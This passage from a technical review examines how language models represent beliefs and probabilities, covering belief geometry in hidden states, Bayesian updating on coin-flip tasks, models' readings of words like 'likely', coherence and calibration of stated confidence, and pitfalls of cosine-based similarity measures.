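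Emneby and colleagues confirm that the network uses a belief-like code, though not the directions that an unpenalised regression finds. Their test does not show that earlier layers update a belief distinct from the next-token prediction, because they intervened at the last normalisation step, just before the output, and because the belief and the prediction determine each other in Mess3.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how a one-layer transformer computes its beliefs. With the two coins, evidence from each flip simply adds up, in any order. In Mess3 the hidden state changes over time, so an exact observer has to update the belief step by step, but attention processes all earlier tokens in parallel. The researchers found that attention adds a separate correction for each earlier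 token:

approximate belief = starting belief + Σ (belief given one token alone − starting belief)

Older tokens get less weight because the hidden state has had more time to change. This produces a different fractal from the correct one. The second half of the layer, which processes each position separately, then turns it into something close to the exact beliefs.

### From known processes to ordinary text

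Ordinary text depends on many hidden variables at once, so a belief covering every combination of them could be impossibly large. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five hidden processes running in parallel. The model saw each combination of their outputs as a single token. A belief about every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, whereas separate beliefs about the five processes take ten, two for each. During training, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95 percent of the variance in the model's activations fell to about ten, and each process had its own set of directions, perpendicular to those of the others. Pretrained language models appear to separate variables less cleanly. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) reports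 that variables which change independently over a text occupy overlapping, non-perpendicular directions.

Jerpelea (2026), *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, put a known process inside readable English. While the language model Gemma-2-2B wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea pushed its hidden states along one of eight unrelated directions at every token. From one token to the next, the active direction usually stayed the same and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. An ideal observer who knows the ring and Gemma's exact token probabilities can identify the active direction for 76 percent of tokens. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on this text alone. A ridge probe on its hidden states identified the active direction for 58 percent of tokens and explained 49 percent of the variance in the ideal observer's beliefs.

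Much of this success comes from recognising the eight directions rather than learning their order. A control model, trained on text in which the active direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 52 percent accuracy and an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. The first model's advantage of 0.08 disappeared when Jerpelea looked only at tokens before the first change of direction, where the ring gives no information, as expected if the model had learned the order of the ring and used it to update its estimate of the active direction.

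The researchers in the experiments above trained their own networks, whereas *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) used a pretrained model, Llama-3.2-1B. The model was given long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The hidden states for different means lay along a smooth curve, as did those for different spreads. When the hidden state was set halfway along the straight line between the states for means of 300 and 700, the model predicted numbers around 500 but with far too much spread. Moving the state along the curve instead kept the spread close to the intended value.

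When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, Llama adapted much faster than an observer who assumes the distribution never changes. A hundred numbers after the jump, that observer would still expect a mean of about 336. An observer who allows for sudden changes would also adapt quickly, so the speed does not show that Llama's updates are wrong.

Sarfati and colleagues measured the prediction of the next number, although they describe the hidden states as encoding a belief about the mean and spread. After 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, the uncertainty about the mean has a standard deviation of only about 10, while the next number still has a standard deviation of about 100. The experiment does not show whether the model represents the smaller uncertainty. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) has a similar limit, because the axis it finds inside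 pretrained models tracks the uncertainty of the next-token prediction, which is not the same as a belief about a hidden cause.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for a belief that clearly differs from the output. In each of five rounds, their models recommend one of three flights and then learn which one the customer chose. The choice depends on how much the customer cares about price, duration, stops and departure time, which is hidden from the models. The researchers fine-tuned one version of Gemma-2 9B on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and another on the customers' true choices. The first version agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84 percent of the time, and the second 69 percent.

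Linear probes could read the assistant's beliefs from the middle layers of both fine-tuned models, more accurately in the first, but could barely read them from the original model. Inserting a particular belief about the customer partly changed the first model's recommendations, although no single layer or token produced the whole effect. In individual cases, however, a decoded belief closer to the assistant's did not predict choice probabilities closer to the assistant's, so the belief does not fully account for the model's choices.

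All these methods need a correct belief to compare with, and nobody can calculate one for ordinary text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for triangles and similar shapes without knowing what process they might represent. Levinson grouped the features of a sparse dictionary and selected 13 groups whose activity roughly filled such a shape. If a group represents a real belief, the mixture of probabilities should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five groups met this condition on at least some of the data. Levinson also pushed the hidden states towards different corners and used another model to judge whether the text changed as expected. Only one of the five groups gave convincing results on this test, and random groups scored almost as well as most of the others.

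The successful group seems to distinguish first, second and third person. However, the second-person corner was unreliable, and the mixture predicted better than single features only near the corners. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) sets a stricter standard for processes that the experimenter knows. Proposed hidden states must predict how the process moves on new data, and changing them must have the expected effects, so decoding a belief is not enough.

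### Belief inferred from predicted coin flips

Like the estimation tasks of Ma and colleagues, studies of coin flips infer a model's belief from its answers and do not examine hidden states. A single answer can fit different beliefs. A probability of 0.58 for heads could come from someone who thinks there is a 70 percent chance of holding the second coin, or from someone who is certain that the coin lands heads 58 percent of the time. Seeing another head would raise the first person's answer to 0.64 and leave the other's at 0.58, so a series of answers can distinguish the two beliefs.

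*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona et al., 2025) measured the probabilities that open models give to "heads" and "tails" after prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", rescaled to add up to 1. With no example flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads. Models without instruction tuning gave heads roughly 60 to 80 percent even when the prompt stated a different bias. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the stated bias was 0 or 100 percent heads. Including example flips worked better than stating the bias. Three flips brought Llama-3.1-8B's predictions much closer to the right probability, though even 100 did not close the gap.

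To study the updates, they used sequences of 100 flips in which the chance of heads was 75 percent for the first half and 25 percent for the second. They fitted a version of Bayes' rule that gradually forgets:

a ← γa + 1 after heads, or γa after tails

b ← γb + 1 after tails, or γb after heads

estimated chance of heads = a / (a + b)

With γ = 1, every flip counts equally, as in the standard rule. The best-fitting values ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. This discount is severe, though Gupta and colleagues describe it as slight and attribute most of the remaining errors to poor starting beliefs. Over a long sequence, the weights of all past flips add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is about 8.4 flips for Llama-3.1-8B (γ = 0.88) and 1.9 for its instruction-tuned version (γ = 0.47). An observer whose memory amounts to two flips never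 settles on a coin's bias. But forgetting makes sense if the coin may change, as it did in these sequences, so a γ below 1 is not by itself a departure from Bayesian reasoning.

In the coin task of BayesBench, the bias stays fixed. Samanta and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on sequences of 100 flips. They asked each model to predict the next flip by answering A or B, read the probabilities of the two letters, and averaged over both assignments of the letters to heads and tails. If all biases are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

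chance of heads = (number of heads + 1) / (number of flips + 2)

Six heads in eight flips give a probability of 0.70 for heads. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models stayed too close to 0.5 and those of larger models often went too far towards 0 or 1. Accuracy also depended on how the flips were presented. The average error of Qwen's 3-billion-parameter model was 26 percentage points when each flip came in a separate message and 15 when ten came together, although the prompt with ten flips also stated the total numbers of heads and tails.

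Samanta and colleagues interpret the larger models' extreme answers as updating too strongly, but the prompt "Predict the next flip" could also explain them. The best single guess about a coin that lands heads 75 percent of the time is heads. A model that answers the prompt with its best guess would therefore give heads a probability near 1, even if its estimate of the coin's bias were accurate.

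The same problem affects another BayesBench task, which asks about the hidden cause and the next outcome separately. A model sees 50 ratings by a user who belongs to one of four types, and has to identify the type and predict the user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues compared the model's probabilities with the Bayesian probabilities on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap).

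| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 47.3 | 65.7 |

In both families, the largest model was better than the smallest at identifying the type but worse at matching the distribution of ratings. The researchers conclude that models fail to turn what they infer about the user into calibrated predictions. That may be true, but a model that represented the correct distribution would also score badly if it put all its probability on the most likely rating. If that rating had a true probability of 40 percent, the model's distance from the true distribution would be 60.

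## Probability as the model states it

Asking a model to state a probability avoids confusing its belief with its best guess, but it adds a step, because the model has to turn whatever it represents into a number or a word. If it writes "70 percent", it has selected the token "70" over others, but the 70 percent is not a token probability, and nothing in the architecture ties it to the log-odds in the final hidden state.

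Researchers can ask a model for a number, such as the chance of rain, and compare it with the true probability if they know it. Even if they don't, they can check whether the model's answers together obey the rules of probability. If the model uses a word such as "likely", they can compare it with the number people attach to that word, or with the number the model attaches to it in a separate question. If the model rates its confidence in an answer it has given, they can check whether the answer was right.

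### What models mean by "likely"

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven expressions of probability. The expressions were four pairs of opposites, such as "unlikely" and "likely", plus "possible", "even chance" and "almost certain". Each model answered ten times per expression, and the researchers compared the averages with figures that Mosteller and Youtz compiled in 1990 from 20 studies of people.

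On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and nearly matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37. Part of that gap may come from the choice of benchmark. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled a table of 115 expressions from other studies of people and got 46 for "possible", which would reduce the gap to 5 points. People also disagree more about "possible" than about most expressions. Some read it as nearly 0 and others as nearly 50, so an average describes few of them.

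For most other expressions the gaps are smaller. Petridis and colleagues added up the numbers for each pair of opposites.

| Pair | Sum for models | Sum for people |
|---|---|---|
| impossible and certain | 99.9 | 98 |
| very unlikely and very likely | 95.7 | 93 |
| improbable and probable | 91.3 | 84 |
| unlikely and likely | 95.7 | 85 |

The models gave higher numbers than people did to both positive and negative words. Averaged over the two words in each pair, the difference was about 5 points for "unlikely" and "likely", 4 for "improbable" and "probable", and 1 for the "very" pair. The gap was about 2 points wider for negative words than for positive ones, which the researchers treat as only suggestive. The meanings of the words don't require a pair's numbers to sum to 100, though the researchers describe sums near 100 as more consistent. For example, someone can use "unlikely" for 20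 percent and "likely" for 65 percent without contradiction.

A second experiment tested whether each model uses words for probabilities consistently. The model received a number, named a word for it, and in a separate query put a number on that word. The second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano. Some error is unavoidable, because a model that answers with only k different numbers will be off by at least 25/k on average. Always answering 50 gives an expected error of 25. Four small models had slightly larger errors, between 26.3 and 27.7. But the test used only 30 numbers, so the error from always answering 50 could easily differ from 25 by 2 or 3 points, and the four models are best described as about level with that strategy.

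Duan and colleagues report much larger gaps for GPT-4o, one of the models that Petridis and colleagues tested. Their values for GPT-4o are 0.36 for "very likely" (0.85 for people), 0.68 for "almost certain" (0.92), and 0 for "likely" (0.66). They inferred these values from the model's accuracy rather than asking it what the words mean. They had GPT-4o answer science questions using expressions from a list, then fitted a score to each expression so that the scores in an answer predicted whether the answer was right. A low score for "very likely" means that GPT-4o was often wrong when it used the phrase.

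The published scores may have been rescaled, in which case they are not probabilities. All eleven values in the comparison are multiples of 1/31, as they would be if two-decimal scores spanning 0.31 had been stretched to run from 0 to 1. The 0 for "likely" would then mean only that it had the lowest score on the list, and the original differences between expressions would be about a third of those published.

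The fitted scores show that GPT-4o's choice of words carries some information about whether its answer is right. On school mathematics problems, a right answer scored higher than a wrong one about 60 percent of the time with the fitted scores. With the human values, which reflect the usual sense of the words, it did so only 41 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

### Numbers that have to fit together

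Numbers avoid the vagueness of words and allow a stricter test. For any two events A and B,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Suppose the chance of a rainy day is 0.50, of a cold day 0.40, of a day that is both 0.30, and of a day that is at least one of them 0.60. Then 0.50 + 0.40 − 0.30 − 0.60 = 0. If a model gave the same first three probabilities but answered 0.70 for the fourth, it would be off by 0.10 and its answers would be inconsistent with each other.

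In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran an early test of this kind on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 2 models. They used 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics, and asked for each probability separately. They combined the answers into eight identities that should each equal zero. Identities with as many plus signs as minus signs, like the one above, averaged close to zero. Those with one extra plus sign were positive, and those with two extra were higher still. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people. Larger models deviated less from zero.

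Two theories of human judgement explain the pattern. Both assume that the judge has a coherent underlying probability θ but can consult it only by drawing a few samples, as one might recall some past days and count the rainy ones. In the first theory, probability theory plus noise, the judge misreads each sample with a small probability d:

average judgement = (1 − 2d) × θ + d

In the second, the Bayesian Sampler, the judge reads all N samples correctly but combines them with a prior expectation, of strength β, that pulls the estimate towards one half:

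average judgement = [N / (N + 2β)] × θ + β / (N + 2β)

Both formulas become 0.8θ + 0.1 when d = 0.1 in the first and N = 8 and β = 1 in the second. The table applies this expression to the weather example.

| Event | Underlying probability | Average judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cold | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Rain and cold | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Rain without cold | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Cold without rain | 0.10 | 0.18 |
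| Rain or cold | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The first identity still gives 0.50 + 0.42 − 0.34 − 0.58 = 0. The probability of rain, plus that of cold without rain, minus that of rain or cold should also be zero, but it comes to 0.50 + 0.18 − 0.58 = 0.10. Adding the probabilities of rain without cold, cold without rain, and both together, then subtracting that of rain or cold, gives 0.26 + 0.18 + 0.34 − 0.58 = 0.20 when it should again be zero. The error grows by 0.10 for each added term that has no subtracted term to match it. An identity with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms is therefore a weak test, and even a model that answers 0.5 to every question will pass it.

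Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results fit both theories. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because next-word prediction can be described as Bayesian inference, which is an argument from analogy. They also found that repeated answers vary most when they average around 0.5, as the Bayesian Sampler predicts, but answers near 0 or 1 have less room to vary whatever process produces them. A much simpler process would produce the same averages. A model that reported θ four times out of five and answered 0.5 the rest of the time would also average 0.8θ + 0.1. Its representation of probability could then be coherent, and the bias would come entirely from how it produces answers.

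Rounding is another such habit. For example, the probabilities 0.32, 0.42, 0.18 and 0.56, in the order of the first identity, are coherent. Rounded to the nearest 0.05, they become 0.30, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.55, and the identity gives −0.05 instead of 0. Exact coherence is therefore very rare. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that at most 0.21 percent of the judgement pairs it measured met all its conditions exactly, although the typical adjustment needed was only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points per probability.

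### Seven recent models and the law of total probability

Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven recent ones a harder test. If a hidden cause z has several possible states, the law of total probability requires

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z)

In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model is given each source's past accuracy. One source, a newspaper, may be careful or careless, and the correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked the model for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, then measured the gap in log-odds between its direct answer for the overall probability and the sum calculated from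 its other answers. If the other answers were correct, a direct answer of 0.35 would give a gap of 0.20. Near 50 percent, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

A gap can arise because the answers shift with the wording of the question, or because they disagree however one asks. To separate the two, Potash put some items in three wordings, averaged the gaps for each item, and removed the part that wording noise of variance σ² would leave in an average of three:

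persistent gap² = average of (mean gap per item)² − σ²/3

| Model | Average size of gap | Persistent gap | Wording noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

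GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were coherent to within about 2 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap for different reasons. GLM's answers mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several of them would reduce the gap, whereas Gemini's were incoherent in much the same way each time. The persistent gap is a root mean square, so a few large errors can push it above the average gap, as they did for DeepSeek. The estimates are imprecise, and the evidence for a persistent gap is clear only for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. Opus's estimated persistent gap of 0.00 is compatible with a true value of up to 0.14.

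When the self-contained items stated every probability, all seven models had average gaps of at most 0.055. This shows that they can do the calculation, but not that they hold coherent beliefs. The gaps were largest when the text described the evidence only in words such as "usually" and the answer depended on several linked claims. On these items, the average gap reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku, far too large for rounding to explain. More reasoning did not help. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900, and longer reasoning also made no difference when Potash compared different wordings of the same question.

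Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Part of this is unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. The gap can still flag an unreliable answer when the correct one is unknown, but it does not indicate which of the two answers to trust. The sum was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the model.

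*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model's reports fit no single probability distribution, either its beliefs are incoherent or the method of asking does not capture them accurately. Potash's three wordings remove one source of inaccuracy, but not a stable habit such as always reading "usually" one way in questions about the cause and another way in questions about the outcome.

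### Confidence and being right

With confidence ratings, researchers know which answers were right. The usual score is the expected calibration error. It sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence and compares the confidence in each bin with the accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) gives an example of how calibration error can mislead. Model A always reports 90 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time, so its calibration error is 0. Model B is right 80 percent of the time and reports 95 percent confidence when it is right and 60 percent when it is wrong, so its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16. B has the worse score even though its confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which A's constant 90 percent cannot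 do.

B scores worse because the score mixes two quantities that signal detection theory keeps separate: sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and the criterion, which reflects how freely the model gives high ratings. Relabelling B's two ratings as 100 and 0 would make B perfectly calibrated without adding any information, but no relabelling of A's ratings would help anyone find its mistakes.

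Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, applied the full theory to Llama-3-8B, its instruction-tuned version and instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. Each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven sampling temperatures, which makes 168,000 trials. Confidence in this study is not a rating that the model states. It is the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer:

confidence = (1/L) × Σ log p(token)

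where L is the number of tokens.

In people, changing the rewards for different kinds of error moves the criterion without changing sensitivity. Cacioli predicted that temperature would do the same, but it changed both. In the base version of Llama, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the criterion from −2.51 to −1.43, so high confidence became less common. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 75 to 86 percent, while accuracy fell from 59 to 34 percent. Temperature changed the answers without making the model better informed. That chance probably rose because a high temperature produces more improbable wrong answers, which are easy to spot.

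The study also reports that confidence varies more among right answers than among wrong ones in all three models, but this result is less secure. Cacioli later reanalysed the same trials in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* and corrected the automatic marking, which had missed 53 percent of one model's right answers and 26 percent of another's. The table shows the spread of confidence among wrong answers divided by the spread among right ones, for one set of questions at a temperature of 1. A ratio below 1 means that confidence varies more among right answers.

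| Model | First study, line fitted to the rates | First study, direct fit | Reanalysis, old marking | Reanalysis, corrected marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.78 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

For the base model, the conclusion depends on the method. Most of the change came from the analysis, and little from correcting the marking. The first study divided confidence into 20 bins of equal width, which left some nearly empty, while the reanalysis used eight bins with equal numbers of answers. The reanalysis also qualifies the result on temperature, because in three of four models the information that confidence carries about correctness stayed nearly constant as temperature rose.

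Token log-probability also reflects how natural an answer's wording is for the model. Cacioli found that, in most conditions, correct answers from the answer key had no higher log-probability than the model's own wrong answers. Their log-probability was clearly higher only when compared with that of randomly chosen wrong answers.

Ratings that the model states have a different weakness, in that they tend to cluster on a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for confidence from 0 to 100. For each model, three values accounted for 78 to 92 percent of all ratings. Gemini gave 100 for 68 percent of questions and was right on 79 percent of those. The preference for round numbers persisted when the scale ran from 0 to 73 or from 14 to 86. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21 percent of one model's ratings fell clearly outside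 the permitted range.

The ratings were still informative. GPT-5.2 gave a right answer a higher rating than a wrong one 88 percent of the time, counting ties as half. In every model tested, a scale from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers slightly better than the usual scale. In GPT-5.2, meta-d′, which expresses this separation in the same units as d′, rose from 1.84 to 1.92. Changing the scale cannot have changed the information the model had about its answers, so the stated rating must leave out some of that information.

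### Where a stated confidence comes from

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced confidence ratings back through the network to compare two accounts of how they are produced. In the first, the model computes its confidence only when it has to state a rating. In the second, it evaluates the answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result, and retrieves it when asked for a rating. Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on trivia questions.

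The order of the prompt makes it possible to distinguish the accounts. The question and answer come first, followed by a line break, the instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon, after which the model gives its rating. A hidden state cannot depend on later tokens, so the state at the line break cannot reflect the request for a rating. If that state contains a confidence signal, the model computed it before the request.

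To test this, the researchers took the average difference between hidden states on high-confidence and low-confidence trials and added it to, or subtracted it from, the hidden state at a single token. At the line break, this raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35. The same change had no effect at the token just after the line break or at the last token before the answer.

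Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the state at the line break carries an evaluation of the answer or only its content by swapping these states between different questions. Inserting a state from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence trial lowered the confidence rating, and the reverse swap raised it. These shifts were larger than those from swapping states between trials with the same confidence, so the state carries some information about confidence that transfers to an unrelated question.

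The last set of tests blocked attention between tokens along chosen routes. The results below are for a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9.

| Blocked route | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon to the question and answer | about 10% (same as control) |
| Final colon to the line break | about 21%, in layers 30 to 36 |
| Line break to the answer | about 20%, in layers 22 to 28 |

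The order of the layers suggests that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that this rules out computation on demand, which is too strong, although the evidence for a stored value is good. Even the most effective block left about four in five ratings unchanged. The original prompt has more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the colon. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break had no effect there, and the researchers suggest that the information travelled through the tokens in between. Those tokens can also attend to the answer, and the ones after the request could evaluate it on demand. The test didn't exclude this, because it blocked only attention from the colon to the answer. The researchers call retrieval the dominant route in their settings, but not the only one.

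The researchers also tested whether the stored value merely repeats the token log-probabilities. Six measures based on log-probability together explained 10 percent of the variance in stated confidence, while a linear probe at the line break explained 38 percent. The probe can use thousands of coordinates, but overfitting doesn't explain the gap because the researchers tested it on held-out data. The stored state therefore contains more information about the coming rating than the log-probabilities do. That extra information is not necessarily about whether the answer is right. Stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 71 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for average log-probability. Some of the extra variance could reflect a tendency to give high ratings to certain topics or kinds of answer.

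Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models contain a good estimate of their own accuracy but fail to use it when they state their confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, one linear probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly, and another predicted the confidence it would state. The two probe directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04. Pushing hidden states along a confidence direction strongly changed the stated confidence, which in Mistral-7B averaged anywhere from 23 to 99 percent on mathematics problems, depending on the push.

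Perpendicular probes are weak evidence of separate signals, however. Emneby and colleagues found almost perpendicular directions for the same belief when they changed only how they fitted the regression. Miao and Ungar also trained one probe on prompts for an answer alone and the other on prompts for a rating alone. When they took both directions from the same prompt, using differences between averages instead of probes, the cosine reached +0.26 if the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 if it also solved the problem. The relationship therefore depends on the task. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives stronger evidence that the signals are partly separate. In Gemma 3 27B, hidden states just before the answer predicted stated confidence and a calibrated confidence score largely independently.

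### Representation or habit of expression

The number a model gives for "likely" measures a habit of expression. A model can learn from text that people use the word to mean about 65 percent, and give that number when asked, without an internal state corresponding to 65 percent when it uses the word in an answer. The tendency to state confidence as 95 or 100 percent is also a habit of expression, as is any fixed offset between stated confidence and accuracy.

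Sensitivity is somewhat more informative, because ratings that separate right answers from wrong ones must draw on some internal signal, though that signal could be as crude as recognising an obscure topic. Coherence tests fall in between. Persistent inconsistency in a model's stated probabilities can come from inconsistent beliefs or from poor reporting of consistent ones, and a model can avoid it by doing the arithmetic. Token log-probabilities are free of the habits that affect stated ratings, but they measure how likely the model is to produce an answer, not how likely it considers the answer to be true.

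Of these tests, only those that change hidden states measure a representation that produces the stated probability. They identify a representation of the model's stated confidence, which may differ from its chance of being right. Kumaran and colleagues found the effect at the line break both when the model answered in words and when it answered in numbers, as expected if both answers depend on a common value. A stricter test would check whether the direction found with words shifts the numbers by a matching amount.

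## Similarity between activations and similarity in a model's choices

Like its statements of confidence, a model's answers about which words are similar may not match its hidden states. For example, a model asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer to "cat" might pick "rat" even though its hidden state for "meow" is closer to the one for "cat". To compare a model's answers with its hidden states, researchers have to choose a measure of closeness between hidden states, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

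### Cosine similarity and the shared offset

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two hidden states a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two activation vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Their lengths make no difference.

However, the angle between two vectors depends on where the origin is. Suppose three words have the hidden states (10, 1, 0, 0), (10, 0, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 0, 1). Each pair has a cosine of 100/101, or about 0.99, although the words share only the 10. Subtracting the mean of the three (centring) turns the first into (0, 2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and the others into rearrangements of it. Every pair now has a cosine of −0.5. The straight-line distance between any two is 1.41 before and after centring, because centring moves all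 the points by the same amount in the same direction.

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) proves that K centred vectors of equal length always have an average pairwise cosine of −1/(K − 1), whatever they represent. That average is −0.5 for three words and −0.0002 for 5,000. The −0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the words have opposite meanings, and only the differences between pairs carry information.

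Real models have large offsets. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports average cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that at the last layer of GPT-2, the centre of all the token vectors is about three times as far from the origin as a typical token vector is from the centre. If the token vectors differed from the centre in unrelated directions, two of them would have a cosine of about 0.92.

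A shared offset can distort representational similarity analysis because it raises some cosines more than others. An equal increase would leave the correlation unchanged. If the third word in the example were (10, 0, 0, 3), its cosine with the other two would fall to 0.95, although it would still share only the offset with them. Uncentred cosines therefore partly measure how far each word lies from the common direction, rather than how the two words in a pair are related.

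Centring helps in most published comparisons, but not in all. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compares a model's hidden states for 169 demographic groups with survey data. Centring raised the correlation over all groups from 0.19 to 0.30, but lowered it within each of the three types of group tested. The mean also depends on which items are in the set, so adding a thousand verbs changes the centred cosine between "cat" and "dog".

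### Layer, token and prompt

A word has a different hidden state at every layer. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, fitted probes for 58 properties of words in ten models. Frequency was easiest to read in earlier layers, and concreteness and emotional tone in later ones. The final layer was not the best for any property in any model, so researchers who use the last layer, as many do, will get a poor measure of meaning. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that probes identify the input token best in the earliest layers, then worse, then somewhat better again before a final decline, so the layers do not progress smoothly from spelling to meaning.

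Results also depend on which token's activations are measured. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) gave a model sentences to classify, with or without an instruction in front. The instruction made the categories easier to separate at the last token of the prompt but hardly changed the average hidden state over the sentence's own tokens. Someone who measured only that average would conclude that the instruction had almost no effect.

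An extreme case comes from Mamba, a type of network that carries a running summary of the text from token to token. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compares ten sentences on unrelated topics such as pizza and quantum mechanics. The average cosine similarity between the sentences' final summaries was 0.9999, but it was 0.45 when each sentence was represented by the average of the same model's token outputs.

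The prompt has a similar influence. The model's hidden state for "dog" is different after "What is the meaning of the word" than in a news report.

### Global and local agreement

RSA correlates two sets of similarities over all pairs of items, so it measures global agreement. Neighbour overlap measures local agreement. For each item i, the experimenter lists its k most similar items in each system, N(i) and M(i), and counts how many appear in both lists:

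overlap = average over items of |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the expected overlap between an item's k nearest neighbours in two unrelated systems is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of items. With 5,000 words, that is 0.1 percent for the five nearest neighbours and 4 percent for the nearest 200.

The two measures can give opposite results. For example, one system might place six words on a line, with cat at 0, dog at 1, horse at 3, car at 20, bus at 21 and train at 23, while another swaps dog with horse and bus with train. The distances in the two systems correlate at 0.97 because both keep animals far from vehicles, yet no word has the same nearest neighbour in both. Conversely, two systems with many such groups could agree on every nearest neighbour but have poorly correlated distances because they arrange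 the groups differently, with one placing animals next to plants and the other placing them next to vehicles.

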